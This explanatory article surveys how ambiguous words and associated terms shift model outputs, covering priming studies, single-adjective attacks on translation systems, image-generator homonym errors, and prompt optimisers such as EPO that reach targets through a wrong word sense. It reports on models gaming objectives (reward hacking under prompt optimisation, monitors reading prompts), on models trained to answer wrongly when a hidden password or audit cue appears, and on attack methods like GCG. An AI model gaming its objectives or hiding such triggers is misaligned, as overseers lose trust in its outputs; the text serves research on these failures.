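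Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with gender stereotypes. When someone in the prompt walked past a cosmetics store or came near something else that people associate with women, the models guessed that the person was female 34.8% of the time, against 14.2% for a neutral prompt. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, passing by had 73% of the effect of taking part, such as by shopping at the store. Chen and colleagues also measured the odds of "She" against "He" as the next word in four models without instruction tuning. Passing by shifted the log-odds towards the stereotype by 0.66 and taking part shifted them by 0.81, which changed the odds by factors of about 1.9 and 2.2.

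This means that a prompt-editing optimiser can use added words that have no grammatical or logical connection with the target. In the story of Sam in the loft, droppings on the floorboards are a clue to what is behind the boxes. Mentioning that a neighbour keeps a book about caves might also raise the probability of "bat", even though the book has nothing to do with what is in the loft.

Instructions to avoid a sense may not help much. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model to avoid a concept removed nearly all explicit mentions of it, but the output was still closer to the concept than when the prompt didn't mention it. A note such as "this story is not about animals" could therefore introduce the animal sense, though the experiment tested concepts, not word senses. Using a larger model may not help either. *Scaling Down Semantic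 Leakage* (2025) tested whether smaller models leak less, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that the earlier paper found more leakage in larger models.

### Comparing models with people

These results resemble human priming in that an earlier related word affects the response, most strongly where a competing response was already plausible. But experiments on people mostly measure response speed, whereas experiments on models measure which word the model produces.

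Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, narrowed this gap by giving people and 15 open models closely matched tasks. They studied repetition priming, the effect of meeting the same word again. In one task, the models completed sentences that left many words possible. In one of these, Greg looks down and realises what he is missing, and about 15% of people answer "ring". Each target word came up four times, in a different sentence each time, with one, three or seven unrelated items in between.

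In the seven base models, which had no instruction tuning, the log-probability of the target rose by 2.11 to 4.12 from the first occasion to the fourth, multiplying its probability by about 8 to 60. In the eight instruction-tuned models, it rose by 0.61 to 1.85, a factor of about 2 to 6. People produced the target 11.2% of the time without earlier exposure and 41.7% of the time after reading it three times, a nearly fourfold increase. So priming can change what people say and not just how fast they say it, at least when a question has many acceptable answers.

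In people and instruction-tuned models, the effect weakened as the number of intervening items grew. In base models it did not weaken, even with 15 intervening items in another task, which was to judge whether a noun named something living. In that task, two of the instruction-tuned models did worse on a repeated word than on its first appearance, which never happened with people. The largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters, so much larger current models may behave differently.

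Most of the gain in the living-thing task probably didn't come from the repeated noun. The prompt also contained the model's earlier answers, and when Ren and Wang replaced these with dots, base models kept only about 15% of the gain. With the dots, repetition made seven of the eight instruction-tuned models perform worse. The experiments never varied the sense of the repeated word, so they don't show whether models have anything like word-meaning priming.

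Priming also affects the grammar that models use. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven base models a sentence, such as one about someone giving a toy to a man, and then had them finish another, such as "The man saved the …". The models became more likely to use the same construction, with "to", and for most of them the effect was stronger when the second sentence reused a noun from the first. Repeated words strengthen priming in people too. Pucci and colleagues suggest that models may be more sensitive to repetition than people, but they didn't test people on the same sentences.

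### Attractors in translation

Translation can reveal that an added word has changed the sense a model gives to another word. In 2020, Google Translate rendered "spring" in "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as "Quelle", German for a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly chose "Frühling", the season. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) open *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* with this example. They suspected that translation systems rely too heavily on which words appeared together in their training data. "Hot" and "spring" often occur together in texts about water, and the year wasn't enough to outweigh this.

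Emelin and colleagues tested the idea on English nouns whose unrelated meanings have different German translations. In the training data, the German translation of each sentence shows which sense the English noun has, so they could count how often every other English word appears alongside each sense. They called a word that occurs with a given sense an attractor for it. Frequent attractors for "spring" the season included "summer" and "winter", while "hot" and "water" were attractors for "spring" the water source.

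The bias of a sentence S towards sense k is the average of these counts over all the words in the sentence:

B(S, k) = (1/|S|) × Σ_w count(w, k),

where |S| is the number of words. Subtracting the bias towards the correct sense from the bias towards the strongest wrong one gives a single score, which is high when the sentence is full of words that usually accompany the wrong sense. Emelin and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for how common each word is, but the plain counts predicted errors better.

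They trained six translation systems, three on film subtitles and three on news, using the same three types of network for each. For each system, a sentence with a wrongly translated noun scored higher than one with a correctly translated noun in roughly 85% of pairs. They then picked the 3,000 highest-scoring sentences in each domain. Systems made up to 6.1 times as many errors on these as on randomly chosen sentences. The best type of network got 77% to 82% of the high-scoring sentences right, while accuracy on random sentences was as high as 96%.

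Part of this comes from how frequent each sense is. A frequent sense appears in more sentence pairs, so the words around it have higher counts. Emelin and colleagues built another set from the rarest senses, and 73% of its sentences for subtitles and 64% for news were also in the high-scoring set. This suggests that the systems had trouble with rare senses, as human readers do. But the overlap is far from complete, so the neighbouring words probably have a separate effect.

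### The effect of one adjective

Emelin and colleagues then used attractors to cause errors deliberately. They started with sentences of at least ten tokens in which the noun's sense seemed clear. They hid the noun's German translation, used a German version of BERT to fill the gap, and kept the sentence only if the prediction matched the right sense. They also dropped the 10% of sentences most strongly biased towards a wrong sense.

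The program added or replaced one adjective in each sentence, in front of either the ambiguous noun or another noun. Any adjective it put in front of the ambiguous noun had to be one that had already appeared in the training data with that noun in its correct sense. This was meant to exclude phrases such as "flying bat" in a sentence about baseball, while allowing "huge bat". The program then discarded any new sentence whose perplexity, computed with the early language model GPT-2, was more than 20% above the original's.

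This left about 500,000 altered sentences for subtitles and 3.9 million for news. From each pool, the researchers selected 10,000, preferring adjectives that occur much more often with the wrong sense of the noun than with the right one. They used only changes next to the ambiguous noun, because these had worked best. An attack succeeded if the system had translated the noun correctly before the change but afterwards used the wrong sense associated with the adjective.

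One successful attack used the word "bugs". The original sentence describes musicians who replay their songs until they have "worked out all the bugs". The system translated "bugs" as "Fehler", meaning errors. When the program added "nasty" before "bugs", the translation became "bösen Käfer", or evil beetles. An English reader would take "bugs" to mean errors in both versions, since errors can be nasty too and nothing else in the sentence suggests insects.

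Some invented counts show how one word can change the sign of the score. Suppose the counts for the sentence's 16 words total 320 for the error sense and 240 for the insect sense, which gives averages of 20 and 15. Suppose also that "nasty" has occurred 20 times with errors and 185 times with insects. Adding it raises the totals to 340 and 425 over 17 words, so the averages become 20 and 25, and the score goes from −5 to +5. The score only predicts which sentences the translation system is likely to get wrong; the system doesn't compute it.

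Success rates ranged from 4.62% to 24.39%. Choosing samples by attractor counts was up to 4.25 times as effective as choosing them at random. These rates are modest, but the method is deliberately weak, since it makes only one change and selects sentences without querying the system it attacks. A prompt-editing optimiser could try every permitted adjective on the real system and keep any that worked. Each sentence usually gives several candidates, so the share of sentences the optimiser could attack successfully may be higher than the share of candidates that succeed.

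Two bilingual judges checked whether the altered sentences had become ambiguous. They picked the wrong sense in 11.23% of the altered sentences and 11.45% of the unaltered ones, so the adjectives don't seem to have confused people. However, the unaltered sentences came from the high-scoring set, so they were harder than average. The judges rated the altered sentences 3.94 out of 5 for naturalness and the unaltered ones 4.18, but they agreed very little on these ratings. Some of the odd sentences came from mistakes in the training data. For example, "vampire" was occasionally added before "bat" where it meant a baseball bat, because a faulty German translation had once paired the two.

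The attacks transferred poorly from one system to another. For two types of network trained on the same subtitles, only 10% to 18% of the attacks that worked on either type worked on both. Even for two networks of the same type with different random starting values, the share was only 25%. An adjective that changes the sense one model takes from a word may therefore have no effect on another model, so testing a prompt on a second model could expose some such exploits.

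### Language models as translators

The systems that Emelin and colleagues attacked were small networks trained only to translate. Many people now translate with general language models, which were trained on far more text where "bugs" means errors. The rates from 2020 therefore don't show how often one adjective would mislead a current model.

Ambiguous words still cause translation errors, though. *Enhancing Large Language Models' Machine Translation via Dynamic Focus Anchoring* (2025) describes translation by prompting as brittle when a sentence contains polysemous words, specialist terms or other words that depend heavily on context. Sometimes a single confusing word makes the model produce gibberish or fail to translate at all. The paper proposes pointing out the difficult words in the prompt. *DMDTEval* (2025) evaluates how well language models choose the right sense of a word in texts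 from several fields. Neither paper repeats the single-adjective attack, which would directly test whether newer translators still follow the nearest strong association.

### A bat and a ball

Image generators turn a written prompt into a picture, so it is usually obvious which sense of a word the model has taken. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) built an optimiser that edits prompts to try to make the intended object disappear. They targeted Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public code and weights.

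The program learns a probability for each word in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. It draws words from a smoothed version of these probabilities so that a gradient can pass through the choice. Stable Diffusion then generates an image, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classifies it. The program adjusts the probabilities to lower the score of the intended class relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. After 100 steps, it draws 100 candidate prompts. It cannot change the noun that names the object, and penalties discourage unlikely wording and departures from the original prompt.

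Du and colleagues identified four patterns among the successful prompts. In the first, an added object crowded out the intended one because the generator forms its outline sooner. In the second, the two objects merged because they have similar shapes, as when a salmon and a feather became a feather in the shape of a fish. The third was that word order sometimes mattered. The fourth was polysemy, and their main example is "a photo of a bat", which produced an animal, while "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a stick-like object. A map of which parts of the image depended on which words linked that object to "bat".

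The optimiser succeeded for 91.1% of 1,000 object classes when the original prompt was short. This figure covers all four patterns, so it does not measure how often an ambiguous word was responsible. It is also high largely because short prompts are fragile, since random edits succeeded 79.2% of the time. On longer prompts, random edits succeeded 41.4% of the time and the optimiser 81.2%, which is better evidence that the search itself was effective.

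When Du and colleagues ran the search on long prompts without its penalties, it succeeded 91.3% of the time, but the similarity between the new and original prompts was only 0.37, on a scale where identical texts score 1. With both penalties, success fell to 81.2% and similarity rose to 0.84. The penalties made the edits look much milder, but they are unlikely to have stopped edits such as "a bat and a ball", which is both fluent and close to the original wording.

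The ball and the nasty bugs are different kinds of failure. Most people would also imagine sports equipment if they read "a bat and a ball", so Stable Diffusion arguably interpreted the new prompt correctly. The attacker wrongly assumed that the edit kept the same subject because the string "bat" was still there. In the sentence about the songs, the meaning stayed the same for a human reader, and only the translation system's interpretation changed. A success rate that counts both as attacks on the model mixes the model's errors with the attacker's errors about which edits are harmless.

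### Both senses in one picture

Image generators can also take a word in two senses at once, which readers almost never do. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 for a bat flying over a baseball stadium. Eleven of the twelve pictures contained both the animal and a baseball bat. The researchers called this homonym duplication.

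Rassin and colleagues used 17 prompts with 12 images each and reported duplication in 80.3% of 216 images. That makes only 204 images, and their counts for the individual prompts add up to 164, or 80.4% of 204, so the 216 is probably a slip. The high rate reflects how they chose the prompts. Most homonyms have a default sense in DALL-E 2, and only "bass" and "date" gave both senses without any context. For the rest, they usually added words that favoured the other sense while leaving the default one possible. "Fan" by itself gives the cooling device, but "A fan at a hot sports event" gave a device and a supporter in all twelve images. A more specific word normally prevented duplication. For example, "A fruit bat is flying over a stadium" gave only the animal.

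DALL-E 2 also showed a visual form of semantic leakage. When Rassin and colleagues asked for "a fish and a gold ingot", the fish was golden in every picture, but it never was when they left out "gold". In another prompt, they described a tall bird with long legs and a long neck beside a construction site, without using the word "crane", and DALL-E 2 drew both the bird and a construction crane. Presumably the description evoked the concept of a crane, which brought in the word's other sense. A filter that looks only for ambiguous words in the prompt would miss this.

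In *Schrödinger's Bat*, White and Cotterell (2022) suggest that CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts, represents an ambiguous word as something close to a sum of its meanings. To see how Stable Diffusion handles a sum, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated words, such as "dog" and "lake". Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, but this figure covers only pairs for which they had already seen both appear. They then estimated which directions in the encoding correspond to the two senses of a word like "bat". By removing one direction and strengthening the other, they could steer the picture towards the sense they wanted.

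On this account, a translator may start with the same mixture of meanings but has to choose one when it writes a German word. An image generator doesn't have to choose, so both meanings can appear in the picture. A language model writing English has to choose a word, but it can write "bat" without choosing a meaning.

Newer image generators duplicate homonyms less often, at least with very short prompts. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 homonyms as single-word prompts to eleven open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and generated 50 images per word with each model. Human judges found more than one sense in about 5% of the images. This figure isn't comparable with the 80% for DALL-E 2, because Rassin and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke duplication. The word "date" allows a closer comparison because both studies used it alone.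 DALL-E 2 showed both senses in 7 of 12 images, compared with 6.9% of images from the newer models. The newer models' rate also varied widely between words. It was 59.5% for "heel" and 2.5% for "crane".

Kaskov and colleagues also tested whether a language model could prevent duplication by expanding each word into a full description. With one image generator, duplication fell only slightly, from 5.54% to 5.03% by human judgement. Expansion helped more when the ambiguity came from translation. The Russian word for a romantic meeting isn't ambiguous, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit. When the researchers gave an image generator English translations of unambiguous Russian words, half of the pictures showed the wrong sense. Expanding the Russian prompt before translating it reduced this to 22%.

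For some words, the longer description did not keep the generator to one sense. After expansion, the generator gave more than one sense of "spring" in 80% of its images and of "cape" in 84%. A language model wrote these descriptions to improve the prompts, and no optimiser was searching for a second sense.

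## Reaching a target word through the wrong sense

When the target is an English word, an optimiser can raise its probability through the wrong sense, and no translation or picture will reveal which sense it used. Graham and colleagues found a case of this while testing optimisers on ContextBench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

### The story task

A model may behave well in every test and badly in some situation that nobody tried. Graham and colleagues want programs that find such situations by rewriting part of a text until the model's behaviour changes. They also want the rewritten text to be fluent, because fluent text is more likely to occur in real use and researchers tend to learn more about the model from it. ContextBench has 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the program must write text that strongly activates a particular feature inside a model. In 500,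 it must edit a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. The other ten use models that researchers trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, which the program must find.

The story tasks come from 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, but the main results use only the first target word. Each story has a fixed opening, one editable sentence, and a fixed ending that stops just before the final word. In one story, Max tries a new mountain trail, and the editable sentence says he checked the forecast and packed extra water. The trail is steep, and when Max reaches the summit he is either "triumphant" (the source word) or "injured" (the target word). The score is the logit difference between the two. One optimiser made the kind of edit Graham and colleagues hoped for, changing the sentence to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose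 unsuitable gear", which gives the reader a reason to expect an injury.

### How EPO searches

Thompson and colleagues designed the optimiser that produced this sentence, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided method of swapping tokens that researchers first used to find prompts that bypass models' safety training. GCG keeps the prompt with the best score, however unreadable it is. EPO adds a penalty for text that isn't fluent and keeps several prompts at once, each the best for a different weight on fluency.

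For a weight λ, EPO looks for the prompt t that maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p_i,

where f(t) is the original score, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and p_i is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. The second term is the fluency penalty, which appears here as an addition because log p_i is never above zero. The formula printed in ContextBench has −f(t) in place of f(t) but leaves the second sign as it is here. Minimising that expression would reward improbable text, while maximising it would reward prompts that fail at the task. It is presumably a misprint, since Graham and colleagues also write that a higher λ gives more fluent output. Cardoso and colleagues print the version to be minimised with both signs reversed, which is consistent.

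With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, the search runs as follows.

1. The program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, it uses the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a token from the shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants to get their real scores and their fluency.
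5. For each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10, it keeps the variant with the highest L_λ. The same variant can win for several values.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 300 times. The final prompts range from fairly readable ones with modest scores to gibberish with high scores, and a person can choose among them. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0. In the story task, Graham and colleagues start the search from the story's original sentence and run it for 150 rounds.

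The search often gets stuck because each variant changes only one token. If a useful word consists of two tokens, swapping in either one alone produces nonsense, so the program may never reach the version that contains both. Thompson and colleagues reduce this problem by restarting the search every 30 rounds from a single surviving prompt.

Graham and colleagues tried two other remedies, both of which let a second model change many tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, the program sends its current candidates to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and prompts it for close paraphrases with better grammar, versions that keep the key words and change the rest, and free rewrites. The new sentences join the search. In EPO-Inpainting, the program stops every 15 rounds and keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the score, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a model that fills gaps using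 the text on both sides, rewrites the rest. EPO-Inpainting requires a separate score for each token, which the story task doesn't provide, so the story results cover only EPO-Assist.

In the story task, GPT-4o helps EPO-Assist without access to the target word, so it can't determine whether a key word in a candidate supports the intended sense or another one. If the candidates contain a clue to the wrong sense, GPT-4o will probably keep it and write a better sentence around it.

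Graham and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the whole task, including the target word, without EPO. Among outputs that met their fluency criterion, GPT-4o achieved a better logit difference than EPO in 87.5% of stories and than EPO-Assist in 83.3%. EPO beat human-written edits in 76.6% of stories. So gradients may not be needed when the target is an ordinary word and a capable language model is given that word.

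### The shingles edit

In another story, a young politician proposes a new healthcare plan. The editable sentence says that he worked with policy researchers and studied similar systems abroad. At the end, economic experts analyse the proposal and find it either "sound" (the source word) or "rash" (the target word, meaning hasty). A person might write that the politician drafted the plan in a weekend and consulted nobody. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

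Shingles is an illness that causes a rash. Graham and colleagues conclude that EPO used "shingles" to prime the model towards the medical meaning of "rash". "Shingles", "fever" and "headache" often occur near "rash" in medical text, so they are probably what Emelin and colleagues call attractors for that meaning.

The example is less clear than it looks, partly because of its grammar. The story ends with "found it to be", and the skin complaint would need an article after those words, as in "a rash". Only the adjective, meaning hasty, fits. The medical words may have made the string "rash" more probable even though the finished sentence can hardly be about skin. If so, the edit resembles semantic leakage, and it is unclear whether the model ever interpreted "rash" in the medical sense.

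The second is that the edit removed the original sentence, which was the main reason to expect "sound". Part of the gain in the logit difference may therefore come from "sound" becoming less likely. A useful control would be an equally garbled sentence without medical words. If the logit difference rose almost as much, the mention of shingles would explain little of the gain.

In any case, the edit fails the task. It contains nothing about whether the plan was hasty, so a researcher could not use it to learn what makes a model expect that judgement.

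### How often it happened

To estimate how common such shortcuts are, Graham and colleagues picked 20 stories at random and checked the edits by hand for inserted target words, other meanings and reversed implications. In one reversal, EPO changed the likely ending from "secure" to "vulnerable" by adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system.

| Optimiser | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning | Reversed the implication |
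|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ContextBench gives inconsistent counts for GCG. In the text, it mentions only one use of another meaning and one reversal for EPO and GCG, but in the table it lists two uses of another meaning and no reversals for GCG.

The sample is too small to estimate the true rate precisely. One case in 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%. Even zero cases in 20 are compatible with a rate of up to 16%, so the count doesn't show that EPO-Assist avoids the problem.

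A larger sample would give a more precise rate, but only for these stories. The rate depends on how many of the target words have a second sense that a few words can bring to mind. If only four of the 20 target words had such a sense, a single case would mean that EPO used the wrong sense in a quarter of the stories where it could. A set of stories built around ambiguous words would probably give a much higher rate.

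The most common shortcut, inserting the target word itself, may also have hidden some cases. EPO did this in eight of the 20 stories, where another route may have added little to the score. Graham and colleagues suggest rejecting any candidate that contains the target word. That would have stopped those insertions but not the shingles edit, which doesn't contain "rash". The filter might even make such edits more common. When Thompson and colleagues banned "dog" from their prompts, the search found "canine" instead. "Canine" at least has the right meaning, but optimisation doesn't favour a synonym over a clue to the wrong sense if the clue scores higher.

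### Whether a fluency penalty protects

The shingles edit is nonsense, so it is natural to hope that a stronger fluency penalty would have prevented it. In some cases it would. Suppose, in an invented example, that the intended edit raises the logit difference by 2 and has a cross-entropy of 4, while a garbled wrong-sense edit raises it by 5 and has a cross-entropy of 7.5. With the penalty, the wrong-sense edit wins if

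5 − 7.5λ > 2 − 4λ,

which is true when λ is below 3/3.5, or about 0.86. Four of the eight weights that Thompson and colleagues used are below this value and four are above it. EPO would therefore keep the wrong-sense edit for half of the weights and the intended edit for the other half, and someone who looked only at the more fluent prompts would see the intended one.

The penalty stops working if the wrong-sense edit is nearly as fluent as the intended one. EPO might have found a sentence such as "He had drafted it during an outbreak of shingles at his old school." Suppose this edit also gains 5 but has a cross-entropy of 4.2. It then beats the intended edit whenever 3 > 0.2λ, which is true for any λ below 15. The largest λ in the original experiments was 10.

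Raising λ above 15 doesn't help either, because the program can also leave the sentence unchanged. If the original sentence has a cross-entropy of 3.8, the scores are as follows.

| Sentence | Gain | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3.8 | −3.8 | −19.0 | −53.2 |
| Intended edit | 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 | −18.0 | −54.0 |
| Fluent wrong-sense edit | 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | −16.0 | −53.8 |

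The wrong-sense edit wins for every λ below 12.5 and the original sentence wins for every λ above that, so no value of λ selects the intended edit.

A gap of 0.2 is realistic because cross-entropy is an average over tokens. In a 20-token sentence, it corresponds to a total difference of 4, which is the increase from replacing one token with another that is about 55 times less probable. A single out-of-place word such as "shingles" might add no more than that. A sudden change of subject does make text less probable, so the penalty works slightly against wrong-sense edits, but at ordinary weights the effect is small compared with a gain of several logits.

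Graham and colleagues also use a cut-off. For each method, they report only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human text (very low values often mean that the prompt repeats a word). The upper limit is generous, since Thompson and colleagues found that ordinary 12-token passages average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and treated anything below 6 as normal. These figures come from different models and texts, so they aren't directly comparable, but even the garbled edit in the invented example, which scores 7.5, would pass Graham and colleagues' cut-off.

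In the story task, the cut-off still excluded everything GCG produced and 566 of EPO's 940 outputs. The average gain of EPO's outputs fell from 2.40 to 1.80, and the largest fell from 19.19 to 11.28, so some of the biggest gains came from the least fluent text. Graham and colleagues don't report how many of the excluded outputs used a wrong sense.

The correlation of 0.94 between negative cross-entropy and human ratings doesn't bear on this problem, because the raters judged only how natural each sentence was. A well-written sentence about shingles would deserve full marks. Five people rated 80 edited sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from "completely unnatural" to "perfectly natural". The methods also differ greatly in fluency, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between GPT-4o's clean sentences and EPO's garbled ones. The correlation may be weaker among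 sentences that are all fairly good, where an optimiser has to choose between a fluent edit that uses the intended sense and a fluent edit that uses the wrong one.

A fluency penalty could even make the remaining exploits harder to notice. A reviewer might skim over an outbreak of shingles in a story about healthcare, but would probably look more closely at a sentence like the one EPO produced.

### Features inside the model

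In ContextBench's feature tasks, the target is something inside the model that researchers have found with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of a language model. It approximates each activation vector x as a sum,

x ≈ x_0 + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where x_0 is a constant vector, d_i is a direction and f_i(x) is the strength of that direction in x. The training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one token. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as French text or references to celebrities. A language model often writes a label for the feature after seeing examples that activate it.

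These labels can be wrong. Graham and colleagues describe a feature whose label led GPT-4o to write prompts that barely activated it. EPO, which uses the activations and not the label, showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". For another feature, the strongest examples in a text collection suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO found prompts mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly.

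EPO activated the features more strongly than GPT-4o in 97.3% of cases, the reverse of the story results. This is probably because GPT-4o has learned what "rash" means but has to rely on labels and examples to work out what a feature responds to. With the fluency cut-off, EPO also beat GCG on 92.4% of features. When Cardoso and colleagues compared the two on raw activation, without a cut-off, GCG did better on 63.2% of 486 features. They attribute this partly to EPO's population, which tends to fill up with small variations of one prompt, while their version of GCG improved six separate prompts.

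A shortcut can be a useful result in these tasks. Graham and colleagues point out that if a feature's label names a concept but the feature responds to particular words, a shortcut can reveal the mismatch. Suppose a feature is labelled "hasty decisions" and an optimiser activates it with a sentence about a shingles rash. This would be a failure in the story task, but here it would show that the label is wrong and that the feature probably responds to the word "rash" in any sense. Graham and colleagues inspect shortcuts manually to separate informative ones from meaningless ones.

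The opposite mistake is also possible, because an optimiser searches for the strongest activation and may show only one of the things a feature responds to. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Activations above 5 nearly always came from such phrases, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. Researchers call a neuron or feature like this polysemantic, a term that is easy to confuse with "polysemous", which describes words. If a feature responds to two senses of a word, an optimiser may return prompts only for the sense that activates it more strongly, and the researcher may never learn about the other.

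### Whether features separate senses

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether features distinguish the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they recorded which feature was most active on the shared word. With a good set of features, the most active feature should be the same when the meanings match and different when they don't.

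The table shows how often the top feature was the same for three publicly available autoencoders.

| Language model | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

For Gemma-2-2B, the top feature was the same in 70% of the pairs with different meanings, almost as often as in the pairs with the same meaning. The top feature is therefore little help in telling which meaning a sentence uses. These features come from Gemma Scope, the collection that also supplied about half of ContextBench's features. An optimiser that maximises such a feature could often use either sense of a word.

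The models themselves may still distinguish the senses. The test looks only at the most active feature, which may represent something other than meaning, such as the word's spelling, while weaker features carry the sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In GPT-2 small, the features distinguished different meanings better from about the sixth of its twelve layers onwards, so the model seems to work out the sense gradually. The publicly available GPT-2 autoencoder in the table uses layer 4. In autoencoders that Minegishi and colleagues trained on that layer, accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the number of features grew eightfold, then levelled off.

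Changing how the autoencoder is trained might also help. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild the first one's directions from a limited set of parts. Training penalised the first autoencoder for directions that were easy to rebuild, which pushed it towards features that don't combine several concepts. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary autoencoder had one feature for "cookies" in both baking and web browsing. With the penalty, one feature responded to baking and two to web privacy. The penalty also separated sudden flashes from the Flash software, which had shared a feature.

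Levinson looked for features that had split, so these examples show that the method can separate senses but not how often it does. In GPT-2 large, scores for how well a written description predicts a feature's activity rose by 7.6% on average, while the error in reconstructing the activations rose by 9.3%. The Gemma autoencoders had not finished training, so those results are less certain. Separate features would improve prompt optimisation because a researcher could target the baking sense of "cookies". They would not help when the target is a word in the output, since "rash" still has a single logit for all its senses.

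### Other kinds of gaming

The tasks with hidden triggers led to different shortcuts. In some of them, the model answers science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password. EPO found a one-word password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a two- or three-word password, probably because getting only part of a password right doesn't raise the score. It sometimes got wrong answers in other ways, such as by adding a second question that confused the model. Another model answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues gave EPO a better target for this model by using labelled examples to find a direction in its activations that detects the trigger. When EPO maximised activation along that direction, its prompts came much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time.

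Later studies have measured how often prompt optimisers game their objectives, but they didn't count wrong-sense exploits separately. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compared two methods in which a language model rewrites the prompt, on 148 writing tasks with automatic checks, such as a minimum length. A separate language model judged whether each optimised prompt gamed the checks. It flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, which uses written criticism, and 37% of those from PrefPO, which compares the outputs of two prompts and revises the worse one. The two methods passed the checks at almost the same rate, 84.5% and 82.4%, so the pass rates didn't reveal the difference in gaming. The gaming figures depend on what the judge model counted as gaming, and they can't be compared with the hand count for the stories.

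When a language model writes the prompt, it may state the exploit openly. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on tasks whose scoring rules had deliberate flaws. In one task, half the questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the model scored only if it followed the hint. Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the strategy in plain language, and a monitoring model could detect it by reading the prompts. In most runs, GEPA's instructions encouraged it to look for exploits, but a check without this encouragement suggested the same pattern.

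A wrong-sense exploit may be harder to spot because it needs no instruction. The word "shingles" can raise the probability of "rash" just by appearing in the text. Wahi (2026) makes a similar, more general point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that people can read prompts but may find it hard to foresee what a small change in wording will do. To recognise the shingles edit as an exploit, a monitor would need the target word, its intended sense, and the words that tend to accompany its other senses.

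## Replacing words with synonyms of the wrong sense

The shingles edit raised the probability of "rash" by adding words associated with its medical sense. Ambiguity also causes trouble when an optimiser replaces words, because a word has different synonyms in each of its senses. In a synonym substitution attack, a program replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, changes its answer. The classifier has made a mistake if the text still means the same. But a synonym for another sense of the original word may change the text's meaning, and the new answer may then be right.

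Researchers did most of this work between 2019 and 2023 on small classifiers, often versions of BERT fine-tuned for one task, so the success rates are out of date. The findings about meaning still matter because attacks published in 2025 and 2026 use many of the same word lists and similarity checks.

### The search for a changed label

The program starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly. It lists candidate replacements for each word, works out which words affect the classifier's answer most, and tries replacing those first. After each swap it checks the new text against a set of constraints, and it stops when the label changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe the goal as a text x′ for which

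F(x′) ≠ F(x), and C_i(x, x′) is true for every i,

where x is the original text, F is the classifier and each C_i is a constraint. The constraints can require the new text to keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, or look unaltered. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet would satisfy all of these except the first.

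The table shows how four attacks chose candidates and checked meaning, according to *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. "Counter-fitted" embeddings are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

| Attack | Candidate replacements | Checks on meaning |
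|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Synonyms from WordNet | None |
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity of at least 0.5, sentence similarity of at least 0.878 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 words that BERT predicts for the position | Sentence similarity of at least 0.2 |
| BAE | 50 words that BERT predicts for the position | Sentence similarity of at least 0.936 |

### "Recommend" and "urge"

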